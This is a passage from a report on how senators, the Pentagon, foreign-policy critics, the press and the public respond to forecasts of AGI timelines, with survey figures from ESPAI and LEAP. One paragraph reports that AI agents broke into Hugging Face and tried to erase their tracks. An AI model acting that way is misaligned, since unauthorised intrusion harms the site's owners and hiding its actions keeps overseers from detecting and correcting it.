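Two years later, senators heard a more urgent warning. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders had invited members of both parties to meet Geoffrey Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark on 16 September. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which funded the national security survey and the Federation's forum. Much of the evidence on how Washington receives early timelines therefore comes from a survey and events linked to one organisation.

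The briefing was private, so the public record consists of what people told reporters afterwards. Hinton, asked how long Congress had to act, answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), relaying NBC News. He said predictions for superintelligence had fallen from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now said only a few years.

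Hinton was right about the direction, at least since 2022. "Many researchers" is also defensible, but "most" would not have been, given the dates in ESPAI and LEAP. His own forecast in June, that AI would probably match Einstein within twenty years, was more cautious than the one he relayed.

His year was a deadline for legislation, not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Laws take time to write and enforce, so someone who expects superintelligence in five or ten years could still think Congress should act within one.

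Sanders had invited both parties, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a South Korean report that drew on NBC and the news agency AFP. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said afterward that people had only the last few minutes left to meaningfully control AI agents. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans was enough reason to take the danger seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution.

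Kennedy could make the same argument even if he thought superintelligence was fifty years away or very unlikely ever to arrive. Warren's argument depends on a date, and that date is far more extreme than anything in the surveys.

Party loyalty could explain the empty Republican seats as well as dismissal could, since Sanders is one of the Senate's best-known left-wingers. Other Republicans were already working on AI risk. Ted Cruz told NBC that he hoped his committee could take up a bill on catastrophic risks, and Nathaniel Moran had joined Ted Lieu in proposing a law that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Kennedy had a similar bill, which stalled when another Republican, Rand Paul, refused to let the Senate pass it without a vote, but that objection alone doesn't show what Paul thinks about timelines.

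An incident in July revived these talks, according to SBS News. AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and tried to erase their tracks. Politicians reacted more strongly to this incident than to the forecast dates they had heard for ten years.

### Hurrying instead of slowing down

The Trump administration has drawn a different conclusion from rapid progress. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the president's executive orders prioritize removing barriers to AI over adding restrictions. They also quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June the president directed the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models faster.

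This rejects the restraint that Hinton and Sanders want, but not their timeline. An official who expects AI to decide the next war has more reason to hurry if the decisive systems are five years away than if they are fifty. Congress has meanwhile told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, which suggests that some in Congress think advanced AI is worth planning for.

Early dates can support the case for opposite policies. If a campaigner persuades a general that AGI will arrive in 2030, the general may favor a treaty or a larger procurement budget, depending on whether he or she fears the technology or China more.

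### The foreign-policy critics

Some specialists in foreign policy think Washington already takes AGI too seriously. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, makes the most hostile case in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world, with a machine god, a paradise for believers and an apocalypse for everyone else. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero".

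One of his reasons is that AI companies, defence contractors and officials who buy weapons all profit from the belief that AGI is near. Another is that extrapolations like those in *AI 2027* look precise but rest on dubious assumptions. Above all, he thinks AI can't supply judgement, which depends on values, meaning and having something at stake. In his view, armies can automate gathering information and firing weapons, but people will still have to decide what matters.

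The point about motives is a good reason to discount what companies and contractors say. It applies less to superforecasters or the researchers in ESPAI, who mostly have nothing to sell. Lindsay's claim about judgement is more important, but most timelines are about whether machines can do certain tasks, not whether they care about the results. An AI could, for example, meet LEAP's definition of AGI without caring about the results.

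Lindsay also argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves, and that anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who write that AI could bring either a race nobody controls or the supremacy of one power. They are admitting that they don't know which will happen, which is not a contradiction. Even if their book were incoherent, that would not be evidence against a survey or model built by someone else.

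His own forecast is also far more confident than his argument can justify. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that he is wrong about the nature of intelligence, and that in that case the LEAP experts' figure of about 20% by 2039 is reasonable. His overall estimate should then be at least:

0.05 × 20% = 1%

That is small, but it isn't approximately zero, and it is the same chance that Kennedy thought high enough to worry about.

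Lindsay doesn't believe the date and dislikes the subject, but he still worries about AI. He worries that governments will start wars because they expect too much of it, that officers will lose the habit of thinking, and that a collapse in AI investment could cause a financial crisis.

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in September 2025, makes a milder criticism. According to AllMind's summary of the same title, the essay argues that the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely soon, and that the United States should concentrate on getting existing AI into use across government and industry, as China does. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reported the same argument from two analysts and noted China's progress in robotics.

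Others have made similar arguments. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, urged the country to act like a marathon runner rather than a sprinter, arguing that the benefits will go to whoever adopts AI widely. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Even Schmidt changed his emphasis. He and Selina Xu wrote a *New York Times* article urging people to stop obsessing over AGI, according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

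These critics forecast that AGI is far off, and they also claim that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. The two claims need separate evidence, because the second could be true even if AGI arrives in 2030. Factories and ministries would still have to learn how to use it.

Foreign-policy writers also disagree with each other. Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* takes the opposite view. It cites a growing number of experts who think AGI may come soon and warns that the United States has "no time to spare".

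### What the press passes on

News reports often leave out the conditions attached to a forecast. SBS News, for example, turned a deadline given by Hinton into a prediction. Its headline says, in translation, that without safeguards people will probably lose control of AI within a year, but in the article he says that Congress has about a year to act.

Neither SBS News nor NDTV Profit compared Hinton's remark about researchers with any survey of researchers. The omission is minor, since both were relaying American reports about a politician's event, but their readers would not have learned from the coverage that ESPAI and LEAP give much later dates.

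The 2024 hearing produced a similar change. Toner told senators that some insiders thought AGI could be one to three years away and that she didn't know when it would come. A Time article afterwards called AGI "an impending reality that demands our immediate attention".

Coverage of expert surveys tends to lead with danger rather than dates. Portfolio's headline about ESPAI 2024 says, in translation, that it isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid, while Playtech's headline about the Cybernews poll says that researchers are warning about AI's greatest risk. Both articles give the timelines later. Newspapers had also picked out the extinction figure from ESPAI 2023. Readers could easily learn that experts are worried without learning when they expect anything to happen.

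*AI 2027* has a different problem with its title. Lindsay writes of "prophetic technologists" who say that a godlike machine will arise in 2027. Kokotajlo was by then moving his own estimate later, but the scenario's writers had chosen to put a year in its name, which encourages readers to treat it as a promise.

Magazines also publish outright rejections. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, O'Sullivan attacks technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. O'Sullivan's objection is about who gets to define the future, so a reader could share it and still expect AGI next year.

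In these few articles, a forecast can reach the public as a certainty, a scare or a joke, but seldom as probabilities spread over a range of years. The sample is too small to show how the press as a whole treats timelines.

### What the public expects

In LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. The institute asked when an AI model would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

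The groups disagreed much less about the near future. All three expected the record to grow from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. The two sets of answers imply the following doubling times, counting each date as the end of the year.

| Group | Eight-hour tasks | Doubling time, April to December 2026 | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
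| Experts | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
| Public | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

For the public, the second figure comes from growth from 3 to 8 hours over eleven years:

11 years / log₂(8/3) ≈ 7.8 years, or 93 months

The public's median forecasts imply that AI's time horizon would double by Christmas and then take almost eight years to double again. Few respondents can have expected this. The two medians may come from different people, and someone who sees a fair chance of progress stopping will give a later date without expecting a slowdown. But the experts' and superforecasters' answers show a weaker version of the same pattern, so all three groups seem to have expected the trend to hold for a few months and doubted that it would continue after that.

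In the project's first waves, LEAP's public panel had about 1,400 members, largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so it wasn't a simple random sample. The institute reweighted their answers to match the US population, which can correct for age or education but not for an unusual interest in forecasting. People who never volunteer for such studies might give quite different dates, or none.

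A date of 2037 also doesn't show that the public has rejected the experts' forecasts. Most people have probably never heard of METR's time horizon, so many panelists may have been guessing. To measure dismissal, a survey would have to show people an expert forecast and ask whether they believe it and why.

The public's forecasts also changed less than those of the other groups. In both 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at Level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

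The public doubts the date but still worries about AI. Only 42% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. About two thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, nearly the same share as among experts. And 39% expected it to make people worse at difficult decisions, slightly more than expected an improvement. These worries don't depend on AGI. A parent who thinks chatbots are already harming her children's friendships wouldn't be reassured to learn that AGI is twenty years away.

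People's expectations for AI in general can also differ from their expectations for their own jobs. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 39% of Americans expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do most of their own work by then. The two questions are about different abilities, and AI may well be able to make such a discovery before it can do physical jobs. But the gap suggests that many people can accept a dramatic forecast about AI without expecting it to affect their own work, so believing an early date may not lead them to prepare for it.
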